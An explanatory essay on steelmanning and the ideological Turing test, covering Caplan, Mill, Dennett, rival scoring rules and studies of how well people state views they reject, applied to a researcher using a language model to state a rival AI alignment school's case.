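# Steelmanning rival research schools and ideological Turing tests for language models

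## What steelmanning and the ideological Turing test ask for

An ideological Turing test (ITT) tests whether someone who rejects a view can state it so well that the people who hold it accept the statement or take it for one of their own. The name comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In the ideological version, someone who rejects the view takes the machine's place. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Ideological Turing test* also lists the name "political Turing test", from a 2020 paper by the philosopher Michael Hannon.

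Steelmanning is often confused with the ideological Turing test. A steelman is the strongest possible case for a position, whether or not the people who hold it would argue that way. The word reverses "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's argument that a critic sets up to knock down. According to an entry on LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about both practices for years, the two have similar motivations but work differently. The difference matters to anyone who asks a language model to make the case for a view they do not share, because a fluent answer could be a steelman or an imitation of how the view's holders argue, and it is seldom labelled as either.

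### Caplan's proposal

The test began as a reply to a remark about who understands whom. Sophie Roell, in *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, an interview for the website Five Books, asked the economist Paul Krugman whether liberals were so sure of being right that they paid conservative arguments little attention. Krugman said the reverse was true. A liberal, or a "saltwater" economist, could say coherently what the other side thought; a fierce anti-Keynesian asked to explain a Keynesian argument could not "get it remotely right". (Saltwater economists are the broadly Keynesian ones, who favour government spending to pull an economy out of a slump. The label comes from the coastal American universities where many of them taught, and their rivals inland were the "freshwater" school.)

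Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, responded on the economics site Econlib on June 20, 2011, in a post about representing opponents correctly. He quoted the remark without its opening words, "In my experience with these things". This minor omission made Krugman's claim sound more universal than it was, as one of the blog's readers complained.

Caplan doubted Krugman's conclusion but liked the question, and he pointed out that one could measure which side understood the other instead of speculating. He proposed joining a chat room with five liberals picked at random from people with social science doctorates. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking the questions and voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

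The judges in this sketch are adherents, meaning people who hold the position under test. One reader suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals far more easily than conservatives. If that is right, a test with outside judges measures how well a statement fits the outsiders' stereotype. Because the impostor appears alongside five real believers, a voter who guesses blindly will pick the impostor one time in six, which gives the organisers a baseline for chance. Live questions make it hard to rely on a memorised speech. Caplan proposed a contest between two people and set no threshold for success, so later testers have had to choose their own rules for what counts as a pass.

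Caplan added conditions on who may be compared with whom. The economist Don Boudreaux had advised comparing intellectuals with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers. Caplan also wanted people from the same field. If the novelist Ayn Rand could not explain Keynesian theory, that would prove as little as Krugman failing to explain the political philosophy of Robert Nozick, a libertarian. Caplan expected libertarians to win even on equal terms, because members of a minority get practice in the majority's view whether or not they are open-minded. Doctoral students at leading economics departments have to learn Keynesian theory and the standard arguments about market failure to get their degrees, but the curriculum does not require them to learn libertarianism.

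Caplan also argued that it counts against the truth of a position if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and in its favour if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement, as he thought was the case with free trade. He acknowledged that this criterion works poorly for highly idiosyncratic views. That is a large exception, because few people learn to explain an unusual doctrine unless it already attracts them, so agreement among those who can explain it may only reflect who chose to learn it.

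### The older demand

Caplan took his motto from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859): "He who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that." Mill argued that someone who cannot refute the opposing reasons, and does not even know what they are, has no ground for preferring either opinion. He wanted people to hear those reasons from "persons who actually believe them", and to know them in their "most plausible and persuasive form", because hearing them from one's own teachers, along with refutations, is not enough.

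Those are two demands, one about the source of an argument and one about its form, and an argument can meet one without meeting the other. A sincere believer may argue badly, and the most persuasive version may come from somebody who believes none of it. Steelmanning descends from the demand about form, while the ideological Turing test keeps a link to the believers by making them the judges. Even a well-written account by a language model of a school it has read about looks more like the teacher's summary that Mill distrusted than like the believer's own testimony.

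The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the demand into a procedure. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints his four rules for critics, which Dennett credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

1. Restate the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared.
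3. Mention anything learned from the target.
4. Only then criticise.

Dennett worded the rules from memory of letters he had lost. In an endnote, which the wiki article *Rapoport's Rules* reproduces, he traces the first rule to a 1960 book by Rapoport, who attributed it to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Rapoport's own version required only that the critic state the other person's position to that person's satisfaction. Dennett also wants the person to be grateful, so the critic must improve on the original. But the improvement is in how the position is expressed, and the person is there to object if its content has changed.

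Dennett tried this on Robert Kane, a philosopher whose account of free will he rejected, by sending Kane the draft chapter that criticised it. Kane replied that the treatment was "extensive and generally fair", more so than critics usually managed. Others whom Dennett criticised were less cordial, and he suspected that fair criticism is sometimes harder to bear than unfair criticism. Whether someone thanks a critic for restating their view is therefore imperfect evidence of the restatement's accuracy, because their reaction also depends on how they feel about the rebuttal that follows. This is a reason to get their verdict on the restatement before showing anyone the rebuttal.

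### An improved argument may belong to nobody

Econlib's *strawmen steelmen and bad faith* gives an example of steelmanning. Someone says that a higher minimum wage will help everyone now paid less than the new minimum. An economist objects that some of the least skilled will lose their jobs. The economist could also offer a better argument for the other side, based on monopsony. A single employer that dominates a local labour market can hold pay below the value of what workers produce, and a moderate minimum wage can then raise pay without reducing employment.

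The monopsony argument is a decent steelman, but the speaker never made it and may never have heard of it. To pass an ITT, the economist would have to give the speaker's actual reasons, perhaps that full-time work ought to support a family and that employers can afford it. If all the campaigners in town reason like that, none of them holds the monopsony argument, even though it is the strongest case for their position. Neither refuting it nor accepting it would address their reasons.

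*In favor of steelmanning* (Addison, 2023) explains that this drift is built into the practice because the person building the steelman judges what counts as strongest. In Addison's example, a friend recommends getting a dog and talks about how joyful dogs are. The listener, who doesn't much like dogs, picks up on a passing remark that the dog makes the house feel less empty, and concludes that getting a cat would be a good idea. The listener has learned something, but the friend, who was arguing for a dog, would not recognise the result. Addison advises treating a steelman as fan fiction about someone's idea and saying so openly.

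### Which one to practise

*ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) makes the fullest case for putting the ITT first. Rob Bensinger uses the term to mean understanding someone's beliefs and reasoning well enough to describe them correctly, not being able to imitate their jargon. His central point is that what a person believes is a factual question. A steelmanner treats it as if fairness required giving each side some credit, and so answers a different question. Replacing someone's mistaken belief with a better one also makes the mistake harder for both parties to notice. He keeps steelmanning as an occasional tool for thinking up new arguments, provided that people say they are changing the subject.

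Bensinger drew on two people who disliked having their own arguments steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker, had written that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had complained that the supposed improvement is usually weaker than the original. Yudkowsky allowed one good use, which was to tell someone "on my assumptions, the plausible thing that sounds most like this is...". This reveals the speaker's premises and makes no claim about the listener's. The blogger Noah Smith adds in *Against steelmanning* that believers may take an opponent's steelman for a deliberate fake.

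*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (Davis, 2024) reverses the ranking. Davis usually wants to know about the world, and cares about other people's models of it only so far as they help. He could not pass an ITT for believers in extrasensory perception and does not think he loses much by this. But when someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to repair it before answering, because the repaired version may expose a weakness that the critic only half saw, while rebutting the flawed version would teach him nothing. He notes that programmers routinely repair suggested changes to their code in the same way and have no special name for it. He also makes a fair objection to Dennett's fourth rule: he does not want critics to have to pass his ITT before they speak, since that would only make it harder for them to tell him he is wrong.

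It is a good reply, because someone can learn to state the other side's views without being able to translate them into their own terms. In the LessWrong comments under *ITT-passing and civility are good*, a participant describes a dispute in which he could pass the other side's ideological Turing test (ITT) fairly well but couldn't steelman them. He thought his failure to steelman them was what blocked his understanding. He also recalls arguing about free will for over an hour with a religious acquaintance, who finally mentioned that God's perfect foreknowledge made the commenter's thesis true in some sense anyway. They would have found this common ground much sooner if either had tried translating the other's point into their own terms.

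Davis concedes that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes build a worse argument than the one they started with, and he agrees that the remedy then is to make them try the ITT. Readers can tell whether a repair improved an argument only if they know the original. Somebody who wants to find out what a group of researchers thinks therefore needs an accurate statement of the group's position first. Repairs can follow, attributed to whoever made them.

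### Research schools

A research school is a group of researchers who share assumptions about which problems matter and which methods can solve them. Krugman's remark that prompted the ITT concerned one such school, the saltwater economists, as well as political camps. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described rival research programmes as each having a hard core of theory that its members do not revise, surrounded by a belt of claims they can adjust. Outsiders mostly encounter the adjustable claims, because papers written for colleagues who already accept the core tend to leave it unstated. Outsiders' summaries are therefore probably most often wrong about the core.

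Agent foundations is a small school within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Its members want a mathematical understanding of agency, goals and reasoning before they rely on any method for aligning AI, roughly because they doubt that methods developed on today's systems will work on far more capable ones. They ask, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself.

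Prosaic alignment researchers work with current machine-learning methods and their likely extensions. They train models, test them and look for ways to monitor them, expecting much of what they learn to apply to later systems. A machine-learning researcher can spend a whole career without encountering an argument from agent foundations, although researchers in agent foundations can hardly avoid hearing about machine learning. Caplan saw the same imbalance in economics.

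A researcher has practical reasons to want a rival school's case. They may have to review a grant application from the school, decide whether to spend a year on its problems, or learn before publication how its members would criticize the researcher's plan. The school's members are few and busy, but a language model answers at once, and some AI companies say they want their models to state opposing views well.

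The researcher will struggle to notice a distorted answer because they asked about the school precisely because they didn't know it. A weakened version of the school's view leads them to turn down the grant because of an argument nobody made. An improved version can do as much damage and is harder to catch because it reads well. The model may replace the school's odd premises with ones that any machine-learning researcher would find sensible, and the reader then concludes that the two schools hardly disagree, or that an objection to the new premises also refutes the old ones. Bensinger, replying to comments on his post, warned that habitual steelmanning blocks understanding most when a view rests on background assumptions that are "very novel and foreign" to the listener. The objection the researcher most needed to hear may depend on those assumptions.

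## Choosing what counts as a pass

Suppose the researcher asks a language model for the case for agent foundations and shows the answer to members of that school. (The figures here are invented.) The members agree with the model's statement 62% of the time and with their colleagues' statements 60% of the time. When a tester shows them the model's text beside a colleague's and asks which one an outsider wrote, they answer correctly in 70% of trials. Half of them add that the model left out their main premise.

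Whether the model passed depends on the rule for deciding if a statement is good enough. People who have run or proposed ideological Turing tests have chosen rules that reward quite different abilities. A tester should choose the rule before collecting any votes, because with results like these they could later pick a rule that gives the verdict they wanted.

### Detection rate

Caplan's chat room was a detection test. In a detection test, adherents read an outsider's statement mixed with statements by other adherents and say which is the outsider's. The detection rate *D* is the share of answers that are correct. If exactly one of *n* texts comes from an outsider, blind guessing gives a rate of 1/*n*. The outsider passes if *D* exceeds 1/*n* by no more than a margin fixed beforehand.

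The same rate means different things in different formats. Suppose judges really recognise the outsider in a share *k* of trials and guess in the rest. Then

$$D = k + \frac{1-k}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{D - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}.$$

The invented model fails with either two texts or six. With two, a rate of 70% means that the judges recognised the outsider in 40% of trials, while with six, as in Caplan's design, it would mean they did so in 64%.

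Some testers show judges one text at a time and ask whether its writer holds the view. A judge who calls every text fake would then catch every outsider. To correct for this, testers can average the share of outsiders' texts that judges call fake and the share of genuine texts that they call genuine. Judges who guess will then score about 50%, however often they answer "fake".

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes Turing's original test as fundamentally a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a real person without anyone noticing. Standing in for a believer takes more than knowing the arguments. Soon after proposing the ideological Turing test, Caplan listed the questions that would unmask him, in a post at Econlib (2011). He didn't follow the news, so a question about a minor political scandal would expose him. He was bad at faking moods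 such as ambivalence and angst, and he thought a liberal of the 1930s might be easier to imitate than one of his own day, whose vocabulary he had no ear for. A reader objected that the test was meant to show whether people could articulate their opponents' beliefs, not whether they could act out their feelings and interests. That seems right for most of the list, but one of the weaknesses Caplan described would be a gap in understanding. He expected to get carried away when someone asked him for arguments, and to forget that such questions test whether he knows what believers take for granted.

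Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, posed as a liberal, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He discussed the reasons in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). His readers already knew he was a libertarian. He had left out the attacks on free-marketeers that many committed liberals make, and had spent much of his space answering standard objections, as he does when he defends his own views. These three reasons don't count against his grasp of liberalism, but two others do, at least a little. He had steelmanned liberalism through his choice of topic, writing about absolute poverty and not inequality because he found the liberal case on poverty much stronger. And the liberal he imitated liked mainstream economics and judged policies by their consequences, much as Somin does.

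A detection rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it helps to ask judges to explain their votes. Members may also recognize a language model by its layout or uniform tone, without considering whether it got their view right. The hypothetical 70% could consist entirely of such cases.

### Agreement parity

Under agreement parity, adherents rate how strongly they agree with statements without knowing who wrote them. The outsider passes if *a*<sub>o</sub> ≥ *a*<sub>g</sub>, where *a*<sub>o</sub> is the agreement rate for the outsider's statement and *a*<sub>g</sub> is the rate for genuine statements. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone can guess the author. The invented model passes because its statement scores 62 and genuine statements score 60.

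Robyn Dawes and two colleagues used something close to this standard in 1972, before the test had a name. According to Econlib (2013), they had students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements written for their own side. Hawks rejected 16 of the doves' 40 attempts as too extreme, and 11 of 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the hawks' 40 attempts and 8 of 40 by fellow doves. The doves fell 12.5 percentage points short of parity with real hawks, and the hawks fell 2.5 points short of parity with real doves. A tester who required adherents to accept every statement would fail real adherents too, since hawks rejected more than a quarter of what other hawks wrote.

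Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, worked the idea out in two versions and registered both before collecting data. Their raters used a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The instructions asked how strongly they agreed with each reason, and deliberately did not ask whether it was good, valid or true. For a rating *r*, the two criteria are

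$$\text{absolute: } r \ge 6, \qquad\qquad \text{relative: } r \ge b,$$

where 6 means "agree" and *b* is the average rating that adherents gave to genuine arguments for their position, rounded to the nearest whole point.

When vegans tried to argue against veganism, their attempts passed 32% of the time on the absolute criterion and 71% on the relative one. The gap arises because non-vegans are lukewarm about their own side's reasons. They gave genuine ones an average of 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". The absolute criterion makes vegans look inept for not arousing enthusiasm that non-vegans don't feel. The relative criterion corrects for that, but its threshold is so low that a reason can pass even if readers are indifferent to it. An average of 4.51 would have raised the threshold by a whole point. A tester can avoid this by comparing unrounded averages.

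Brand and colleagues wanted to reward familiarity with all the reasons a group commonly gives, including the illogical ones. This is a sensible aim for a test of understanding, and it distinguishes the test from steelmanning, but it also rewards platitudes. Members of the agent foundations school would presumably agree that researchers ought to understand the systems they build, and so would nearly everyone else in alignment. Having the rival school rate the same statements would expose the platitudes, since a statement that both schools accept equally readily doesn't show where they disagree.

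The criterion also has no upper limit, so a steelman that members like better than their own arguments passes easily, even if none of them had thought of it. Judges rate only what is on the page, so they don't penalize omissions. This is how the invented model can reach 62% while leaving out the school's main premise.

### Recognition rating

A tester can ask about omissions directly. For a recognition rating, adherents answer whether the text fairly and fully states their own view. The wording is close to Wikipedia's policy on disputed topics, which Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, quotes with approval. Wikipedia's editors aim for articles in which the main parties to a dispute would agree that their views appear "accurately and as completely as the context permits". If *R* is the share of adherents who answer yes, the outsider passes when

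$$R_{\text{outsider}} \ge R_{\text{genuine}},$$

with the right-hand side taken from adherents' ratings of statements by their colleagues.

An adherent asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether a text fully states their view may say yes because they like its tone, without having checked. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people rate AI answers to political questions for approval, bias, fairness, how well they summarised the issue and whether they included the rater's view. The ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers concluded they all measured one thing, a general approval influenced by ideology.

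The tester should ask each adherent to list what the statement leaves out before asking for a rating. For each premise listed, the tester compares the share of adherents who listed it with the share who found it missing from genuine statements. A reasonable rule is to fail a statement, whatever its overall rating, if a larger share of adherents find a central premise missing from it than from genuine statements.

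In the invented example, members who say the model omitted their main premise can hardly also say it stated their view in full, so the rating is at most 50%. This is a clear fail only if members' own statements get a higher rating. Their statements may also omit the main premise, so the comparison is fair only if they wrote them for newcomers.

It also matters whether that half of the members have the same premise in mind. If they do, the model missed something, and one correction may fix the statement. If they name different premises, they disagree about what their school rests on, and no single statement will satisfy them all. At The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin gives the example of a liberal trying to pass for a libertarian, who would have to choose between Robert Nozick's natural rights and David Friedman's argument that free markets make people better off. Whichever he chose, some libertarians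 could say he had misrepresented them. Asking a second question, whether other members of the school hold the view as stated, distinguishes a mistaken statement from an accurate statement of another branch's view.

The recognition rating with its list of omissions is the most useful of these marks for somebody reviewing a grant application or trying to anticipate a school's criticism, because it identifies missing premises that such a reader can't supply. Whether members can tell that a machine wrote the text matters much less to this reader. The main drawbacks are that the rating takes more of the members' time than a vote, and that members may list as missing a point they would never have thought to include themselves.

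### Maximum equal approval

Detection, agreement and recognition are standards for stating one position, while maximum equal approval is a standard for answering a question on which groups disagree. Stray first proposed it as a definition of political neutrality for chatbots. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side.

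Stray and colleagues made this precise. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) and *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the approval scores that the two sides give, from 0 to 1. In their survey each person rated the sentence "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the points to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 before averaging. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier *P*(*x*) if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answer of maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

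$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|.$$

Four invented answers to the same question show how the parts work together.

| Answer | *s*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub> | On the frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.30 | 0.30 | no | 0.00 |
| Argues only for the first side | 0.85 | 0.45 | yes | 0.40 |
| Argues for both, the first side at more length | 0.80 | 0.66 | yes | 0.14 |
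| Argues for both at equal length | 0.65 | 0.67 | yes | 0.02 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer any of the other answers, so it is off the frontier and can't win. The answer with equal space for each side wins, although the first side's approval is 0.15 lower than for the answer above it and the second side's is only 0.01 higher. A rule that maximised the approval of the less satisfied side would have picked the answer above it, because its lower approval score is 0.66, against 0.65 for the winner. Stray and colleagues tried such alternatives and got similar results on their data, but the choice of rule may decide the winner when a tester compares only a handful of answers.

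This mark is unsuitable for a statement of a single school's view. A faithful account of agent foundations ought to satisfy its members and leave prosaic researchers unpersuaded, so we would expect the two schools' scores to differ. Editing the text until both schools approved equally would probably remove whatever they disagree about. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, no answer that argued for one side was the answer of maximum equal approval on any of the 20 issues. The invented model therefore neither passes nor fails by this mark. The researcher could ask the model a different question, such as whether alignment research should wait for a mathematical theory of agency, and have both schools rate the answer. Each school could still give a separate recognition rating to the part that states its own view.

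Even then, the standard is hard to carry over from politics to research. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Research schools disagree partly about facts, such as whether methods that work on today's systems will keep working on far more capable ones. An answer that pleases both schools equally could therefore give one of them credit that the evidence doesn't support. The standard does help small schools, because it gives each group the same weight whatever its size, but a school must first be counted as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks the number of groups a test can handle may be as low as three to five.

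### Whether mimicry shows understanding

Caplan called the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom" in his post at Econlib. Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion in January 2014, doubted that passing was even a good measure of understanding. He had in mind the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and the people outside take him for a speaker. Smith thought an ideology was much easier to fake this way than general intelligence, because an impostor could memorise its limited stock of questions and answers.

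Smith's example was Austrian economics, a school that starts from the axiom that humans act. If asked why anyone must accept the axiom, Smith could reply that denying it is itself an action, so the denial refutes itself. He had copied this answer from the website of the Mises Institute, a think tank of the Austrian school, and could make no sense of it. But he thought that with some rewording he would have a decent chance of beating a real Austrian economist who had memorised the website less carefully. He also cited Alan Sokal, a physicist who got a deliberately nonsensical paper published in a cultural studies journal.

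The strongest objection from readers who replied at Noahpinion was to the Sokal example. According to one, the journal's editors later said that the paper rehashed outdated points, and that they would have rejected it from someone in the humanities but accepted it because a physicist wrote it. If so, Sokal never passed for an insider. Another reader wanted to forbid copying. Smith replied that the problem was paraphrase, and that forbidding paraphrase would make the test impossible. A third argued that anyone who can recite an ideology well enough understands it, and that if the ideology is all bluster, its believers understand it no better. Smith replied that faking an ideology is so much easier than faking a mind that someone who passed would still be faking.

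Another reader pointed out that students can also memorise exam answers, and nobody abolishes exams for that reason. Someone who had sat mathematics exams added that memorising gets a student only so far, because professors change the problems enough that solving them takes real insight, though he doubted that this would work in every subject. This seems to be the best answer to Smith, because although stock answers prove little, a test can ask for answers to altered problems instead.

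Smith's objection applies more strongly to a language model than to an economist. The model's training data may well include the Mises Institute's website, and language models are good at rewording. A fluent statement of a school's familiar themes is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond exposure to its texts. Follow-up questions help. A reader of the blog Experimental History, discussing a test that used statements of around 100 words, argued that judges should be able to ask writers why they hold a view and what they make of contrary evidence. For agent foundations, a tester could take a result too recent for anyone in the school to have discussed in print, ask the model what members would say about it, and then ask the members. A model that repeatedly gets this right can predict the school's objections, which is what the researcher needs for the grant review, whether or not that counts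 as understanding.

Mimicry can also fail when the writer understands the position. Somin knew the standard liberal arguments, but most readers still thought his attempt had failed. Brand and colleagues call the ability to mimic others' beliefs "necessary if not sufficient" for productive disagreement. This is consistent with Somin's case because they require so little mimicry. They put every argument into the first person and cut out the jibes before anyone rated it, so that nobody could lose for having the wrong tone. Arguing with a group may well require reproducing the reasons it accepts, but it surely doesn't require sounding like a member.

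### Approval and truth

Adherents approve of a statement when it matches what they believe, and they would do so just as readily if the belief were false. If their approval depends only on that match, learning that they approve should not change one's confidence that the position is true.

Brand and colleagues collected an argument against Covid vaccines that read, after editing, "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". A person with that fear could sincerely agree with it, and an outsider who wrote it would deserve the pass. Brand and colleagues warned raters in the instructions that nobody had checked the facts. Approval doesn't establish that an argument is true, even when opposing sides approve equally. Stray bases the fairness of the standard on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, and says explicitly that it doesn't depend on the views being equivalent.

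A stricter version of the test unintentionally makes the result depend on whether the view is true. The forum post *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* requires the outsider to include all relevant information, avoid making the other side look irrational, withstand long questioning by experts, and answer every argument that the outsider would use against the position. The post concludes that nobody with a knockdown argument against the view can pass. A reply points out that an outsider may then fail without having misunderstood anything. The adherents may never have heard the objection, or may have no good answer to it. The ban on omissions is worth keeping, but if a school's members have no answer to an objection, a model that invents one misstates their view.

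## How well people state views they reject

Psychologists and sociologists have tested how well people state views they reject since at least 1972, and a language model's score should be compared with their results. On well-known public disputes, outsiders do almost as well as believers. Specialist fields are much harder, and the best-known success came from someone who had spent nearly a decade among the specialists.

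### Public disputes

Brand and colleagues recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of three disputes that divided Britain in the early 2020s, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer imagined chatting with someone who shared their position and someone who rejected it, and gave three reasons each person might offer for their own view. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale without knowing which side the writers were on. Every reason got ten ratings from people who held the position it supported and ten from people who rejected it.

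The pass rates below use the relative criterion, which sets an outsider's reason against the rounded average for genuine ones.

| Position stated | Outsiders who stated it | Average for genuine reasons | Average for outsiders' reasons | Outsiders' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | Non-vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | Vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | Opponents of the vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
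| Against Covid-19 vaccines | Supporters of the vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For Brexit | Remainers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Against Brexit | Leavers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

The outsiders' average is below the genuine one in every row, so no group reached agreement parity on unrounded averages. But the shortfall is at most 0.26 of a point for veganism and Brexit, and 0.57 and 0.75 for the vaccines. The 54% pass rates understate how well the outsiders did, because genuine reasons would often have failed too. Opponents of the vaccines gave their own side's reasons an average of 5.57, below the threshold of 6. (At that threshold the relative and absolute criteria are the same, yet the paper gives 54% for one and 49% for the other, so one of those figures is probably a mistake.) Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates show a surprising failure or a surprising success.

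Vegans and people who refused the vaccines did no better than others, although Caplan had expected members of a minority to have an advantage. People who said they often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents did no better either, contrary to Brand and colleagues' prediction. If anything, supporters and opponents of the vaccines who discussed them more did slightly worse. These self-reports are unreliable, and a vegan who spends hours on the topic may spend them with other vegans. Extra exposure may also make little difference when the task is to list three reasons that most people already know.

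Before writing, participants in the veganism and Brexit groups also said whether they thought their opponents had good reasons for their views, and whether they thought them ignorant, irrational or immoral. The questions came from *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, in which Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues found that people think their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons. Participants who passed the test thought better of their opponents. The difference was tiny for Brexit, where an estimated 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

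For veganism, the association between understanding opponents and tolerating them depends on the criterion for passing. Under the absolute criterion, an estimated 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, against 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures are 58% and 56%. Non-vegans passed the absolute criterion more than twice as often as vegans did. If non-vegans also judge vegans less harshly than vegans judge them, these group differences could produce most of the association under that criterion, even if understanding and tolerance were unrelated within each group.

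*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols in Experimental History, describes a 2019 study in which 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party. The party was chosen at random, so about half of them had to lie. Anyone who convinced most readers earned a bonus. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for correct guesses. They were right about 50% of the time, which is what chance would produce.

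Readers were no better at spotting impostors posing as members of their own party than those posing as members of the other. They called too many statements real, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They rated impostors as identifying with the party just as strongly as genuine writers, which suggests that the impostors neither understated nor exaggerated their partisanship. Writers' predictions of how many readers they would fool were right on average but almost unrelated to how individual statements did. Strong partisans could imitate the other side as well as moderates could.

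A statistical classifier that Nichols trained on the text could still tell real statements from fake ones about 70% of the time. It may have detected something about the views themselves, or only about sincere writing. One reader of the blog who tried an online version recognised a real statement before finishing it because it was long and rambling and included a specific local anecdote.

The result shows that partisans can write a plausible paragraph for the other party, but not whether they could keep it up under questioning. Mastroianni suggests trying longer statements or letting judges talk to the writers. He also notes that genuine partisans may struggle to fill 1,000 words convincingly, and that everybody may start to look suspicious under interrogation. Anyone who gives a model a harder version of the test should therefore give adherents the same version.

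People do worse at some tasks of this kind. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans paid supporters and opponents of the American health care law known as ObamaCare to describe the most common arguments on each side, and compared the results using language-processing software. Mastroianni says people didn't do a good job, and wonders whether this was because of the topic or because they listed arguments instead of writing a whole statement. The list format can't be the whole explanation, since Brand and colleagues also asked for lists. A likelier explanation is that Yeomans asked for the *most common* arguments, and someone can give a reason that adherents accept but still be wrong about which reasons they usually give.

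Robyn Dawes's hawks and doves, whose counts appear above under agreement parity, fall somewhere in between. They are usually cited as evidence that opponents exaggerate each other's extremity. But the psychologist Clark McCauley, whom Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, says only the doves did so significantly, while the hawks showed "only a weak tendency". Even the evidence about the doves is limited, because hawks rejected only five more statements by doves than by fellow hawks. If each statement counts as one independent trial, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in four.

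Dawes and his colleagues offered two explanations for the exaggeration. Signs of moderation in an opponent may be harder to take in, or people may exaggerate because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. Caplan thinks a well-designed test reverses the temptation to exaggerate, since a critic who describes a view accurately is more credible in rejecting it. Mastroianni's writers would have lost their bonus for a caricature, and on average they didn't produce one. This fits Caplan's argument, but the Dawes and Mastroianni studies also covered different topics and were nearly fifty years apart.

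### Specialist communities

Few people outside a research field have heard what its members argue about. Much of the evidence on whether outsiders can learn a field's arguments comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in 1972 began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists, going to nearly all their conferences and talking physics over meals.

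Harry Collins couldn't do the calculations of the gravitational-wave physicists he studied or help build their instruments, but he found he could discuss their work competently with them. He called this interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) describe it as fluency in the language of a practice, which a person can acquire by talking with practitioners without doing the work. Being able to do the work is contributory expertise. Practitioners normally have both. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often have to rely on interactional expertise alone, and Collins and Evans think nobody could assess grant applications without it.

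The idea has roots in an argument about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Doug Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described as almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent. Collins agreed that an individual can learn a community's concepts from its talk alone, provided the community as a whole does the things it talks about. But he still thought computers couldn't be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them the way people socialise a child.

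An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish shows what this fluency involves. Barish directed LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins pressed a dissident's case that the team didn't yet understand the noise in such machines. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. In his annotated transcript, Collins stops here and invites readers who think they have understood the physics in his book to work out how he should reply.

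Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", meaning configured to build up more light inside the instrument, as the large detectors would have to be. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that a different set-up could bring new noise, though he regarded this as tedious technical work rather than a fundamental problem. Collins argues that a clear exposition makes readers feel they know as much as the writer until they have to produce the next move themselves. Readers of a clear summary of a research school, whether a person or a language model wrote it, can test that feeling by trying to produce the next move in the school's argument.

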